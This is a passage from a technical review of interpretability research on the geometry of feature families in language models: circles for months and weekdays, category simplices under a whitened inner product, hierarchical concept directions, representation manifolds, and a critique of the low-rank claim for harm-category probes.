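A smaller experiment by Prieto and colleagues shows the arrangement of one family changing. They generated twelve artificial "months" by picking an angle on a circle and switching each month on with a probability that depended on its distance from that angle. With the default settings, a month at the chosen angle is on 95% of the time and the month opposite it 0.1% of the time. They trained autoencoders of different widths on this data, with and without a ReLU.

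- Below m = 6, the ReLU network arranged the months in the same circular pattern as the linear one.
- From m = 6 to m = 10, it placed them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU to remove the negative readouts. The linear network kept projecting onto the top principal components.
- At m = 12, every month had its own perpendicular direction and the circle was gone.

The change at width 6 makes geometric sense because six perpendicular axes can hold exactly twelve months, with two pointing in opposite directions on each axis. Months half a year apart are natural to pair because they almost never occur together. Data built from a figure of eight and from a sphere gave a similar result, with the two networks matching at widths 2 and 3 and differing at larger widths. Since the data stayed the same throughout, the number of directions depends on the network's width as well as the statistics of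 the family.

### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

In the Wikipedia model with 1,000 dimensions, the month directions form a circle in calendar order when projected onto their top two principal components, and so does the raw month data. The circle thus matches a pattern in the text, where nearby months appear in the same passages more often than distant ones. Prieto and colleagues also found ordered circles for the days of the week in a second collection of web text, and for the months in a small transformer trained to list the words seen so far.

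A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two month directions were perpendicular, so the months are in linear superposition by the paper's definition. Meeting this definition doesn't show that correlation helps, because two unrelated features at 60° in a plane also meet it, and a linear decoder can undo their overlap exactly. The high R² also suggests that the months take up far more than two dimensions, because twelve yes-or-no values are very unlikely to be recoverable this well from a flat circle. A plot of three components does show the month vectors rising and falling as they go around the circle, which is their projection onto the two dimensions where they vary most.

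Less frequent words give more direct evidence that interference helps. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructs it. In real passages, its R² is above 0.5, because words such as the band members' surnames add to its readout. The surrounding words bring the reconstruction closer to the correct value in 81% of the validation passages that contain "Beatles". "Christmas" has a readout of only 0.2 on its own, and words like "December" and "day" add much of the rest. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so a passage that lists only the months does not produce a false "Christmas". However, the network underestimates words in unusual contexts, and the negative bias makes this worse.

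Frequency largely determines which words a model represents with little overlap. In a model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed the linear test at a threshold of 0.5, and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The other 5,405 presumably met neither standard. When Prieto and colleagues widened the network, the representations of the months became nearly perpendicular, while those of the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Two families in the same layer can therefore be arranged differently, and a finding about the months may not hold for a rarer family.

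### Presence-coding and value-coding

Networks can also form circles and maps when the inputs have no correlations. To explain these, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can read, such as "this token is the word cat". A *value-coding* feature is a number that a linear function of the activation approximates, such as a latitude. Twelve presence-coding features arranged in a circle can look identical in a plot to two value-coding features, the cosine and sine of the time of year.

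Two networks were trained on tasks in which every pair of inputs occurred together equally often. The first received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and classified the direction from one to the other as one of eight compass directions. The second added two whole numbers modulo 113, so that the total starts again from 0 after 112. The first network can solve its task by subtracting coordinates, and a linear probe trained on its representations of some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. The second network represented numbers with sines and cosines, which place the numbers on circles.

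To test whether the networks used these values, Prieto and colleagues removed either the value-coding directions or everything else:

| Test accuracy | City directions | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |
| Guessing uniformly | 12.5% | 0.9% |

Keeping only the value-coding directions removed over 90% of the dimensions, but both networks lost only about five or six percentage points. So a network can represent 1,000 categories mainly through two features when its task depends on two numbers.

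The distinction is harder to apply to a language model. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a structure matches the way the features occur together, which would point to superposition. But a linear function can also read the cosine of the time of year from the months' circle in the Wikipedia autoencoder, so the circle meets the definition of value-coding too. The two explanations differ in what caused the circle. The controls could identify the cause only because the experimenters removed the correlations, whereas in ordinary text nearby months occur together and also have nearby values. A representation could also contain both kinds of feature, for instance if each city had its own direction as well as a position on the map.

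### Why co-occurrence produces circles

Word embeddings, the single fixed vectors that simple language models assign to each word, are easier to analyse than the activations of a large model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use them to derive the circle mathematically. For words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that they appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The starting point is the matrix

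Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is zero when two words meet as often as chance predicts and positive when they meet more often. Earlier work had shown that common embedding methods learn the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues.

Suppose M depends only on how far apart two months are, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. Each row of the month table is then the previous row shifted by one place, and its eigenvectors are waves around the year. The wave that completes one cycle a year has a cosine and a sine version with the same eigenvalue, and together they place the months on a circle. The next pair completes two cycles a year. After centring, the twelve months give five such pairs and one wave that alternates in sign from month to month, for a total of eleven dimensions, or K−1.

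How much each wave contributes depends on how co-occurrence falls with distance. If it falls off smoothly, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, so the first two components show a circle and the later ones add ripples. If every pair of months co-occurred equally often, the same calculation would give eleven equal eigenvalues and the months would form a simplex. The months use fewer than K−1 dimensions only to the extent that the faster waves are weak or the embedding has too few dimensions to include them.

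Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the prediction on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The distance between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in how often they occurred together. The four largest eigenvalues fell into two approximate pairs, as the theory requires. The months' positions on the two circles matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. At least four dimensions of the month embeddings therefore carry a recognisable pattern. The paper also extends the theory to other symmetries, such as those of the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. These chords form interleaved circles because their statistics barely change when all the chords are transposed or inverted.

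The months form a circle even without data on how often they occur together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry for a pair of months from M, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order (the researchers left out "May", which is also a verb). Words like "ski" and "beach" were still linked to particular months, and a handful of such seasonal words was enough to restore the order. A family's arrangement can therefore come largely from words outside the family, so an experiment that controls only how its members occur together may miss the cause.

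### The same arrangement from different starting points

If the data determine the arrangement, networks that start from different random weights should reach the same one. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with small networks that had to identify, through a two-dimensional bottleneck, which of several groups of inputs had the largest total. They compared the angles between class directions across 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data. Uncorrelated inputs gave arrangements that varied widely between networks. Inputs correlated in pairs gave partly similar arrangements, in which the two directions in each correlated pair were perpendicular, as in the 2022 experiments, but the angles between different pairs were arbitrary. Correlations that ran in a cycle through all the classes fixed the order of every class and gave nearly identical arrangements.

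Networks with more similar geometry were more often fooled by the same inputs. Small input changes designed to fool one network also fooled another 5% of the time with uncorrelated data, 33% with paired correlations and 98% with the cycle. In image classifiers trained on natural data with ten classes, the overlaps between class directions were also consistent across random starts, correlating at 0.99 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.80 with a ten-dimensional one. The angles between correlated features can therefore reflect structure in the data, whereas the angles between independent features may be accidents of initialisation.

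### What these models leave out

All the autoencoders above use tied weights, so they read a feature along the same direction in which they write it. A later layer of a language model need not do this. Shi and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features on evenly spread unit vectors, the error of a tied linear readout is d/m times that of the best untied one, which is a factor of ten for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Tied models therefore overstate the error caused by overlap, and a change such as the one from a circle to opposite pairs might occur at a different width, or not at all, if the decoder's directions could differ from the encoder's.

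The autoencoders also only reproduce their features. A language model must use "March" to work out which month comes next or whether a deadline has passed, and the city and addition experiments show that such tasks can themselves create geometry. Word embeddings are also limited because they give "May" the same vector whether it is a month or a verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became more regular in later layers of a language model. Their theory does not explain this change or cover parent and child categories.

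There is also no complete theory of when a network will use correlation and when it will filter out interference. Prieto and colleagues say they have not worked out when each dominates. The weight argument indicates which of the two weight decay and a tight bottleneck favor, but a language model's layer contains families with very different frequencies and correlations, and no current theory predicts from those statistics how many directions each family will get.

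## Does each category get its own direction?

We can partly work out how many directions a family needs at a language model's output from the probabilities the output has to produce. The model has an output vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, and it gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final activation. The log-odds of token y₁ against token y₀ are therefore λ·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), a linear function of the activation.

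Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, use this to derive how a model should represent "is an animal" and how that relates to "is a mammal". Their 2023 theory covered only concepts with natural opposites, such as "king" and "queen", so it did not cover "animal", which has none. They conclude that each category has its own vector, but the vectors of related categories share components.

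### The causal inner product

Angles in the final layer are partly a matter of convention. If we multiply every output vector γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every final activation λ by the inverse transpose of A, the products λ·γ(y) stay the same, and so do the probabilities. But the angles between output vectors can change, so calling two of them perpendicular means little until we have chosen A.

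Park and colleagues want an A that makes independently changeable concepts perpendicular. They call the resulting inner product causal and estimate it by whitening the output vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where the mean E[γ] and the covariance are taken over the whole vocabulary. Whitening stretches the cloud of output vectors until it has the same variance in every direction. Subtracting the mean changes every token's score by the same amount, which has no effect on the probabilities.

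### Why a category has a vector with a definite length

Suppose ℓ is the vector for "animal". Adding it to the activation should make animal tokens more likely without changing anything else, including the odds of one animal against another. This changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by ℓ·(g(dog) − g(cat)), so this product must be zero. The same holds for every pair of animals, so all animal tokens have the same projection onto ℓ. All other tokens also share one projection, which is zero with a suitable choice of origin. Park and colleagues set the length of ℓ equal to the projection of the animal tokens.

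Adding the animal vector should also leave the odds of mammals against other animals unchanged, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to the offset that separates them, ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus this offset, so the parent and child vectors are not perpendicular to each other. For example, if the animal vector has length 3 and the offset has length 4, the mammal vector has length 5, and the cosine between "mammal" and "animal" is 0.6.

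The vectors for a family's categories are the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle for "mammal", "bird" and "fish". Park and colleagues prove that the polytope is a simplex if the categories exclude one another and the model can give them any combination of probabilities. If three category vectors lay on a line, for example, moving along that line could not make the third category more likely without changing the odds between the other two.

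A circle is not enough at this layer. Suppose the output vectors of the twelve months differed only in their positions around a circle. January and July would be opposite each other, so their scores could be equal only if both matched the average over all months. Then either all months would be equally likely, or a month such as April or October would be more likely than both. The model could never give January and July half the probability each, whereas a simplex allows every distribution over the months.

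In this theory, K categories with a common parent have K vectors that span K dimensions. The differences between the categories span K−1 of these dimensions, and the component that all the categories share adds the last. "Simplex" here means only that the corners span K−1 dimensions, so the edges can have very different lengths.

### The test on Gemma

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and places each set under more general ones. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the 256,000-token vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2,048 dimensions.

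They estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis. The method multiplies the mean of the category's whitened output vectors by a pseudo-inverse of their covariance, which reduces the weight of directions in which the category's words differ. The result gives the vector's direction, and the projection of the mean onto that direction gives its length. The covariance estimate needs regularisation because many categories have far fewer words than the space has dimensions.

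They fitted each vector to 70% of a category's words and tested it on the rest. The held-out words' projections onto the vector, in units of its length, averaged near 1 for most categories, while those of random words averaged near 0. Child offsets were close to perpendicular to their parents throughout the noun hierarchy, but only with whitening. Meta's Llama-3-8B gave largely the same results.

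They also computed the effect of adding the unit vector from "plant" to "animal". The log-odds of animal tokens against plant tokens rise by 5.1 on average, while those of reptiles against mammals change by only −0.06. But the standard deviation for reptiles and mammals is 1.2, so the odds for a typical pair change by a factor of about three in one direction or the other. These figures are just inner products between the estimated vectors and the words used to estimate them. They are the same for every prompt, and the test involved no generated text.

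### Random words give much the same picture

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these results reveal little about language. It applies Park and colleagues' code to emotions grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and to five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories also form a simplex and show the same perpendicular pattern. Words for joy have projections near zero on the sadness direction, although one might expect opposites to have negative ones. The pattern for animals remains even when random, untrained vectors replace Gemma's output vectors.

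The explanation is simplest when the vocabulary is no larger than the number of dimensions, because whitening can then make all output vectors perpendicular and equally long, whatever the model has learned. With six such vectors of length 1, we can put the first three in an arbitrary parent category and make the first one a child category by itself. If each category's vector is the mean of its members, the parent is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the child is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The offset from parent to child is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its inner product with the parent is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The inner product would also be zero for any other parent category of these tokens and any child category within it.

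Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular to each other. But random vectors in a space this large are almost perpendicular anyway. The cosine between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2,048, or about 0.02. The simplex result is even less surprising, because K random points in d dimensions almost always form a simplex if K is at most d + 1. The abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

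### What the random groups do not reproduce

In reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The final version of the paper adds a control that shuffles the output vectors among the tokens. The word lists for "mammal" and "animal" remain nested, but their vectors are now assigned at random.

| Finding with Gemma's real output vectors | Same test after shuffling |
|---|---|
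| Held-out words have projections near 1 on their category's vector | Projections near 0 |
| Sibling categories, such as "mammal" and "bird", have similar vectors | Siblings nearly perpendicular |
| Child offsets are perpendicular to the parent when estimates use all words | Still perpendicular |
| Child offsets are perpendicular to the parent when each estimate uses its own random 70% of the words | Cosine of about −0.2 |

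The first two findings are good evidence that a category's words share a direction and that sibling categories share part of theirs. High-dimensional geometry alone would not make a vector fitted to some mammals also pick out other mammals. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* does not discuss these controls.

The last row is harder to interpret because we should expect a value of −0.2 for unrelated words. If all output vectors are perpendicular, a child contains half of its parent's words, and category vectors are means, two independent 70% samples give an expected cosine of −0.24. This doesn't happen with real categories because their words share a component, so different samples give nearly the same vector. The control therefore confirms that the shared component exists, which the held-out words had already shown.

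Even for real categories, some of the perpendicularity follows from arithmetic. If a parent's words are divided among its children, the parent's mean is the weighted average of the children's means. The children's weighted offsets from the parent therefore sum to zero, and so do the weighted inner products of those offsets with the parent. The theory also predicts that each offset is individually perpendicular to the parent, so that mammals are no more "animal" than fish. The results approximately support this.

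A further control is weaker evidence than it seems. Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category and found cosines far from zero. They took this as evidence that the original result is not a by-product of high dimension. But if we subtract any perpendicular vector of equal length from the child's vector, the result has a cosine of −0.71 with the vector we subtracted. Unrelated categories would therefore give a large negative value whatever their words meant.

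The example of joy and sadness is compatible with the theory. Park estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them. Under the theory, sadness is a property that a word has or lacks. Words for joy lack it, so their projection on the sadness vector should be zero. A slight positive overlap between the two vectors makes sense if both include a component for "emotion". One can still steer a model both ways by adding or subtracting the difference between the joy and sadness vectors, which the critics worry is impossible if opposites are perpendicular.

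The simplex has little empirical support. Park and colleagues presented it as a main theorem in the first version of their paper and moved it to an appendix in the final version. The mathematical argument still holds under its assumptions, but a plot of a simplex can't confirm it, because random words produce one too. A better test is whether each category's words cluster at its corner. Park and colleagues report that they do, with some spread.

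### Word statistics as an explanation

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) offer a simpler explanation for the remaining structure. They extend the theory that word co-occurrence explains why the months form a circle to parent and child categories. The normalised co-occurrence of two words in text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the WordNet hierarchy.

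Suppose the inner product of two word embeddings depends only on this distance. "Bird" and "fish" are equally far from "animal" and equally far from "plant", so the inner product of (animal − plant) with (bird − fish) is exactly zero. This result doesn't require one concept to change while the other stays fixed.

Nava and Wyart prove that, for regular binary trees, the main components of the embeddings separate broad branches first and finer ones later. The first component depends only on a word's depth in the tree, and the second separates animals from plants. Two more, with equal eigenvalues, separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in simple word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. The perpendicular directions may therefore be real without being a special mechanism for hierarchy, and we should expect them to be only approximate in noisy text.

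### Intermediate layers and longer names

The whitening method works only at the last layer and only for single-token words. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) study intermediate layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth", in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, keeping only facts that the models could already recall.

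Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, is based on how the model gets from a child concept to its parent. In the prompt "Tokyo is part of", they take the activation for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer and the activation for "Japan" at a later one. They approximate how the later activation depends on the earlier one with a linear map, averaged over many examples, then invert the map, keeping only its strongest dimensions. The inverse turns the activation for "Japan" into a direction in the earlier layer's activation space, and averaging over Japanese places gives one unit vector for "part of Japan". To classify a new place, they choose the parent whose vector has the largest inner product with the place's activation.

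For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The averages over all five domains for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Correct parent | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the children's activations | 40% | 16% |
| Linear support vector machine | 55% | 35% |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 75% | 56% |

An edit subtracts the vector of the true parent and adds that of another. It succeeds if the new parent becomes more likely than the old one, even if another answer is more likely still. The new parent was the most likely of all the choices in 31% of cases after the edit, up from 1% before. Random directions of the same length succeeded in 0.14% of cases. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parent labels at test time, accuracy in the four models fell from 74–84% to below 2%, so the vectors do more than distinguish general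 concepts from specific ones.

Being able to read a parent did not guarantee being able to change it. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba, reading was 80% accurate, but only 12% of edits succeeded. Maps fitted on one domain also often identified parents in another, but edits based on them worked much less well. The directions that affect predictions seem to be largely specific to each domain.

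Editing the immediate parent sometimes changed higher levels too. Sakata and colleagues gave cities a new country on another continent, then prompted Llama 3.1 8B separately for the country and the continent. The continent changed in 63% of cases, but the country changed in only 30%. If the model derived the continent from the new country, the continent should change no more often than the country. The country vectors may therefore include a continent component, much as "mammal" includes "animal" in the theory of the last layer, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two prompts contained different examples. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the answers for region and continent stayed correct in 85% of cases.

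These results don't show that each category has exactly one direction in the intermediate layers, because the method always gives each parent one vector. It also sets every vector's length to 1, so it does not test whether child offsets are perpendicular to their parents. Accuracy and editing both peaked when the inverse map kept about 150 to 250 dimensions, but that is the total for a map that covers many categories. In the location data, a single map from places to countries covers up to 263 parents.

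### Why a language model need not form a regular simplex

Image classifiers often end up with a much more regular arrangement. Suppose each label has the same number of images, and training continues after the classifier gets every training image right. In the last layer, the activations for each label tend to contract towards their class mean, and the centred means approach the corners of a simplex with equal edges. This is called neural collapse, and it happens because the training objective treats all labels alike and equal spacing separates the means as widely as possible for vectors of a given length. Strong weight decay can flatten the arrangement, as Stevinson and colleagues found in ten-class vision transformers.

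In next-word prediction, a regular simplex for Gemma's 256,000 tokens would need 255,999 dimensions, but the model has only 2,048. Most texts also have many plausible next words, whereas an image in a classification dataset has one correct label. The model has to match the probabilities of those words, so its activations cannot contract to one point per word without losing information it needs.

A model would easily have room to give each member of a small family, such as the animals, its own direction. But "dog" is plausible in more of the same sentences as "cat" than as "shark", so placing some categories closer together than others can help the model predict these words. If the distances are very unequal, the simplex with the categories as its corners can be almost flat, meaning that the categories nearly fit in a space with fewer dimensions.

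## Can a family take fewer directions than it has categories?

The best-known cases of compression in language models are the days of the week and the months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange each family around a circle in calendar order. A circle takes two dimensions, whereas the class means of the seven days could span six dimensions and those of the twelve months could span eleven.

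### Finding circles in a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues searched the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for groups of latents that together describe one multi-dimensional feature, rather than starting from a list of calendar words. Suppose a model represents something as a point on a circle. An SAE could rebuild that point from two latents, but both would have to be active on almost every relevant input, which the penalty on active latents discourages. The SAE does better with many latents spread around the circle, only a few of which are active at a time. Neighbouring latents then have similar directions, so grouping the dictionary by cosine similarity should recover the circle.

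For GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. For layer 8 of Mistral, with 65,536 latents, they linked each latent to the two with the most similar directions, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and used the roughly 2,700 groups that remained connected as clusters. They then rebuilt the model's activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the principal components.

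The circles usually appear in the second and third components. The first component measures how strongly the cluster is active, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. In Mistral, "winter" falls between December and January, and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday. GPT-2 also has a curve for the years of the twentieth century.

Engels and colleagues found few such shapes. They inspected about 2,000 of the Mistral clusters by eye, and only the days and the months looked clearly interesting. They could not tell whether other multi-dimensional features are scarce, hard to interpret, spread over more than two dimensions or missed by the clustering. A family of twenty animals in five dimensions, for example, would be strongly compressed but might look like a shapeless cloud in a two-dimensional plot. The search therefore shows that circles exist but gives little evidence of how common compression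 is.

### A test for two-dimensional features

Any two directions span a plane, so points in a plane need not belong to a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in one of two ways:

- *Separable.* The two parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude would be if knowing one told us nothing about the other.
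- *Mixture.* The inputs fall into groups that don't overlap, and one group needs fewer dimensions than the whole. This happens if each breed of dog has its own axis and only one breed is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if it cannot be split in either way. By this definition, categories on a regular simplex are a collection of simpler features, while a continuous circle is one two-dimensional feature.

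Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the test uses two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information, in bits, between the two coordinates across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a single line. The band extends on each side of the line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from it. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

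The days in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits and 48%, compared with 2.7 bits and 18% for an artificial irreducible feature. Part of the gap in the mixture index is unavoidable. A line can pass through two corners of a heptagon, so seven equally common days would score at least 2/7, or 29%, even without noise. When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two scores, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The scores can help shortlist clusters, but they can't establish whether a cluster is one feature or whether the model uses it.

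Phrases that fall between days give better evidence that the circle stores a position in the week. In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lies closer to Monday than "very late on Tuesday" does. There would be no reason to expect this if the days were seven unrelated labels that happened to share a plane.

### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

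| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 represents months and days in circles but cannot do arithmetic with them, so a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it. The way months and days occur together in text would produce circles even if the model did not use them for arithmetic.

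The researchers intervened on Llama and Mistral. At the token that names the starting day, they reduced the activation to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle, with the seven days evenly spaced around it. To change Monday to Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Friday. The effect was clearest for weekdays. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

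The plane found by clustering SAE latents worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, it left the new answer 2.0 logits ahead of the old one on average, compared with 2.6 for the plane fitted to the prompts. So the arithmetic uses much the same plane as ordinary text about weekdays does.

This is strong evidence that two dimensions can supply the day of the week to the calculation. The researchers computed Friday's point from its label alone, so the point contained no other information about Friday. But their main measure compares only the old answer with the intended new one, so it would miss cases where the day next to the intended one scored higher than both. All the prompts also followed the same template, and other uses of "Friday" may depend on directions that this experiment averaged out.

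### What a plane can hold

When there is no noise, a linear readout with a suitable threshold, as in the toy models, can pick out any one of twelve months arranged on a circle.

Even one dimension is enough to tell the categories apart if a classifier compares their scores. If category k is at position z_k on a line and has the score z_k·x − z_k²/2, where x is the position of the activation, the category nearest to x always has the highest score. But a single threshold on the line can't separate a category in the middle from those on both sides.

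Representing a family in a smaller space makes it more sensitive to noise. Neighbouring months on a circle of radius 1 are 0.52 apart, while the corners of a regular simplex of the same radius are 1.48 apart. If every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the nearest month is the wrong one about 8% of the time on the circle and about five times in a million on the simplex. Nearly all the mistakes on the circle pick an adjacent month.

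The answers that Engels and colleagues list partly fit this pattern. Mistral got 19 of the month problems wrong, and in 18 of these it chose a month next to the correct one. But 17 of the 18 were one month too early, which could also come from faulty addition. On the weekday problems, only 9 of Llama's 20 wrong answers were next to the correct day, compared with about 7 expected from random wrong answers. All 20 wrong answers were Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. The geometry does make neighbours harder to tell apart, but these errors don't show that this explains how the models fail.

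Mixtures are a more basic problem, and they are the reason a flat circle would not work at the last layer. Suppose a model is unsure of the month and its activation is the average of the activations for the possible months. An equal mixture of January and July is then indistinguishable from an equal mixture of April and October, because both put the activation at the centre of the circle. An equal mixture of February and April points towards March. The strength axis of the cone could distinguish the February and April mixture from a weak "March", but it can't separate the two mixtures at the centre, which have the same strength. This ambiguity is acceptable where the text has already named the month.

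### Circles that bend into other dimensions

The circles for days and months in Mistral also extend into a third dimension. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted SAE reconstructions in three dimensions and found that the loops weave up and down, which a plot of only the first two principal components hides. These loops are representation manifolds, which are curves, loops or surfaces on which nearby points represent nearby values of a concept.

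Bending a loop of months into more dimensions lets a linear readout pick out more patterns. On a flat circle, a linear readout can only rise and fall once a year. It can measure how wintry a month is, but it can't identify the months that end a quarter (March, June, September and December), because that pattern repeats four times a year. A later layer could compute the pattern with nonlinear steps, but a linear readout needs the activation to contain a wave of that frequency, which takes more dimensions. Modell and colleagues make the same argument for values on a line. A curve in p + 2 dimensions can make every polynomial of degree p in the value linearly readable while keeping all the vectors at length 1.

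The number of dimensions depends on what information later layers use. A model that only has to order the months could use two dimensions, while one that has to support a sharp linear readout of each month would use up to eleven. Modell and colleagues doubt the usual assumption that the smaller principal components are mostly noise. Those components often showed clear structure in embeddings of colours and dates from an OpenAI text-embedding model.

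A newer method, the Manifold Probe from *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026), measures this directly. It searches for the functions of a concept that a linear readout can predict best, instead of using a label chosen in advance. For a release year z, it looks for a smooth function f(z) and a linear readout of the activation that agree as closely as possible, then for another function uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

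Modell applied the method to layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020. The best-predicted function was almost exactly the year itself, but linear readouts could also predict several others, so one direction would not be enough. Modell rotated five of these functions to make them as sparse as possible, and the rotated functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Seven decades could span six dimensions, so this is mild compression at most. The result doesn't establish how many such functions the model has, because Modell chose to rotate five and the readouts explained only 34–44% of the variance in the rotated functions on new titles.

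For 17,381 places in the United States, 32 rotated functions picked out many individual states, although two numbers, latitude and longitude, specify a place's location. The states are regions of a continuous map, and the model makes more of them linearly readable than those two numbers alone would allow.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) claim much more extreme compression for harmful content. They trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and describe the space the probes span as strikingly low-rank.

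Each probe learned to distinguish ten prompts about one kind of harm from ten harmless prompts taken from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The probes read the output of the model's attention layers at every token and were about 90% accurate on held-out data. Shah and colleagues then stacked the 55 probe vectors into a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … and found the smallest r for which

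(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ.

They call r the effective rank, but Roy and Vetterli's effective rank is a different measure that has no threshold. With τ = 0.95, r was 1 in every layer of Llama except the second to last. In those layers, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probe vectors. The results for Qwen were similar, but r fell to 1 only at lower values of τ.

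The calculation, as described, does not subtract the average probe vector. Suppose each probe vector is h + a_k, where h is a component that all 55 share and a_k is specific to one kind of harm. Suppose also that the a_k form a regular simplex, which spans 54 dimensions, the most that 55 categories allow. The first direction then has a share of ‖h‖²/(‖h‖² + ‖a‖²), where ‖a‖ is the length of each a_k. This share reaches 95% once ‖h‖ is about 4.4 times ‖a‖, so r = 1 can occur even when the family is not compressed at all. The result shows that the probes point in almost the same direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.95, but it does not show how their remaining differences are arranged.

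The training data make a large shared component likely. Every probe had to separate its harmful prompts from the same kind of harmless instruction, so any difference between the harmful and harmless datasets would help all 55 probes. Those differences include topic and style as well as harmfulness in general. No probe had to distinguish one harmful category from another, such as weapons from fraud, and the accuracy figures do not measure whether it could.

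The words that triggered the probes most strongly suggest that the probes often could not tell categories of harm apart. The top ten words for weapons at layer 16 and the top ten for data theft at layer 19 have nine in common, including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". Shah and colleagues also grouped the probe vectors automatically and compared the groups with the broader headings in the harm dataset. The groups matched the headings no better than chance, so any remaining differences between the probes do not follow the dataset's classification of harms. The average adjusted Rand index was 0.0003, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

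Even the shared distinction takes more than one direction. When the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, average accuracy in Llama fell only from about 90% to 87%. The second set of probes also had much in common, but less than the first. No layer had r = 1 at τ = 0.95, but every layer did when τ was lowered to 0.84.

The 55 probes were trained against harmless text, so their low rank is poor evidence that the model represents 55 kinds of harm in one dimension. A fairer test would train each probe with the other 54 kinds as negative examples and centre the vectors before computing the spectrum.

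### Parts of speech in a few dimensions

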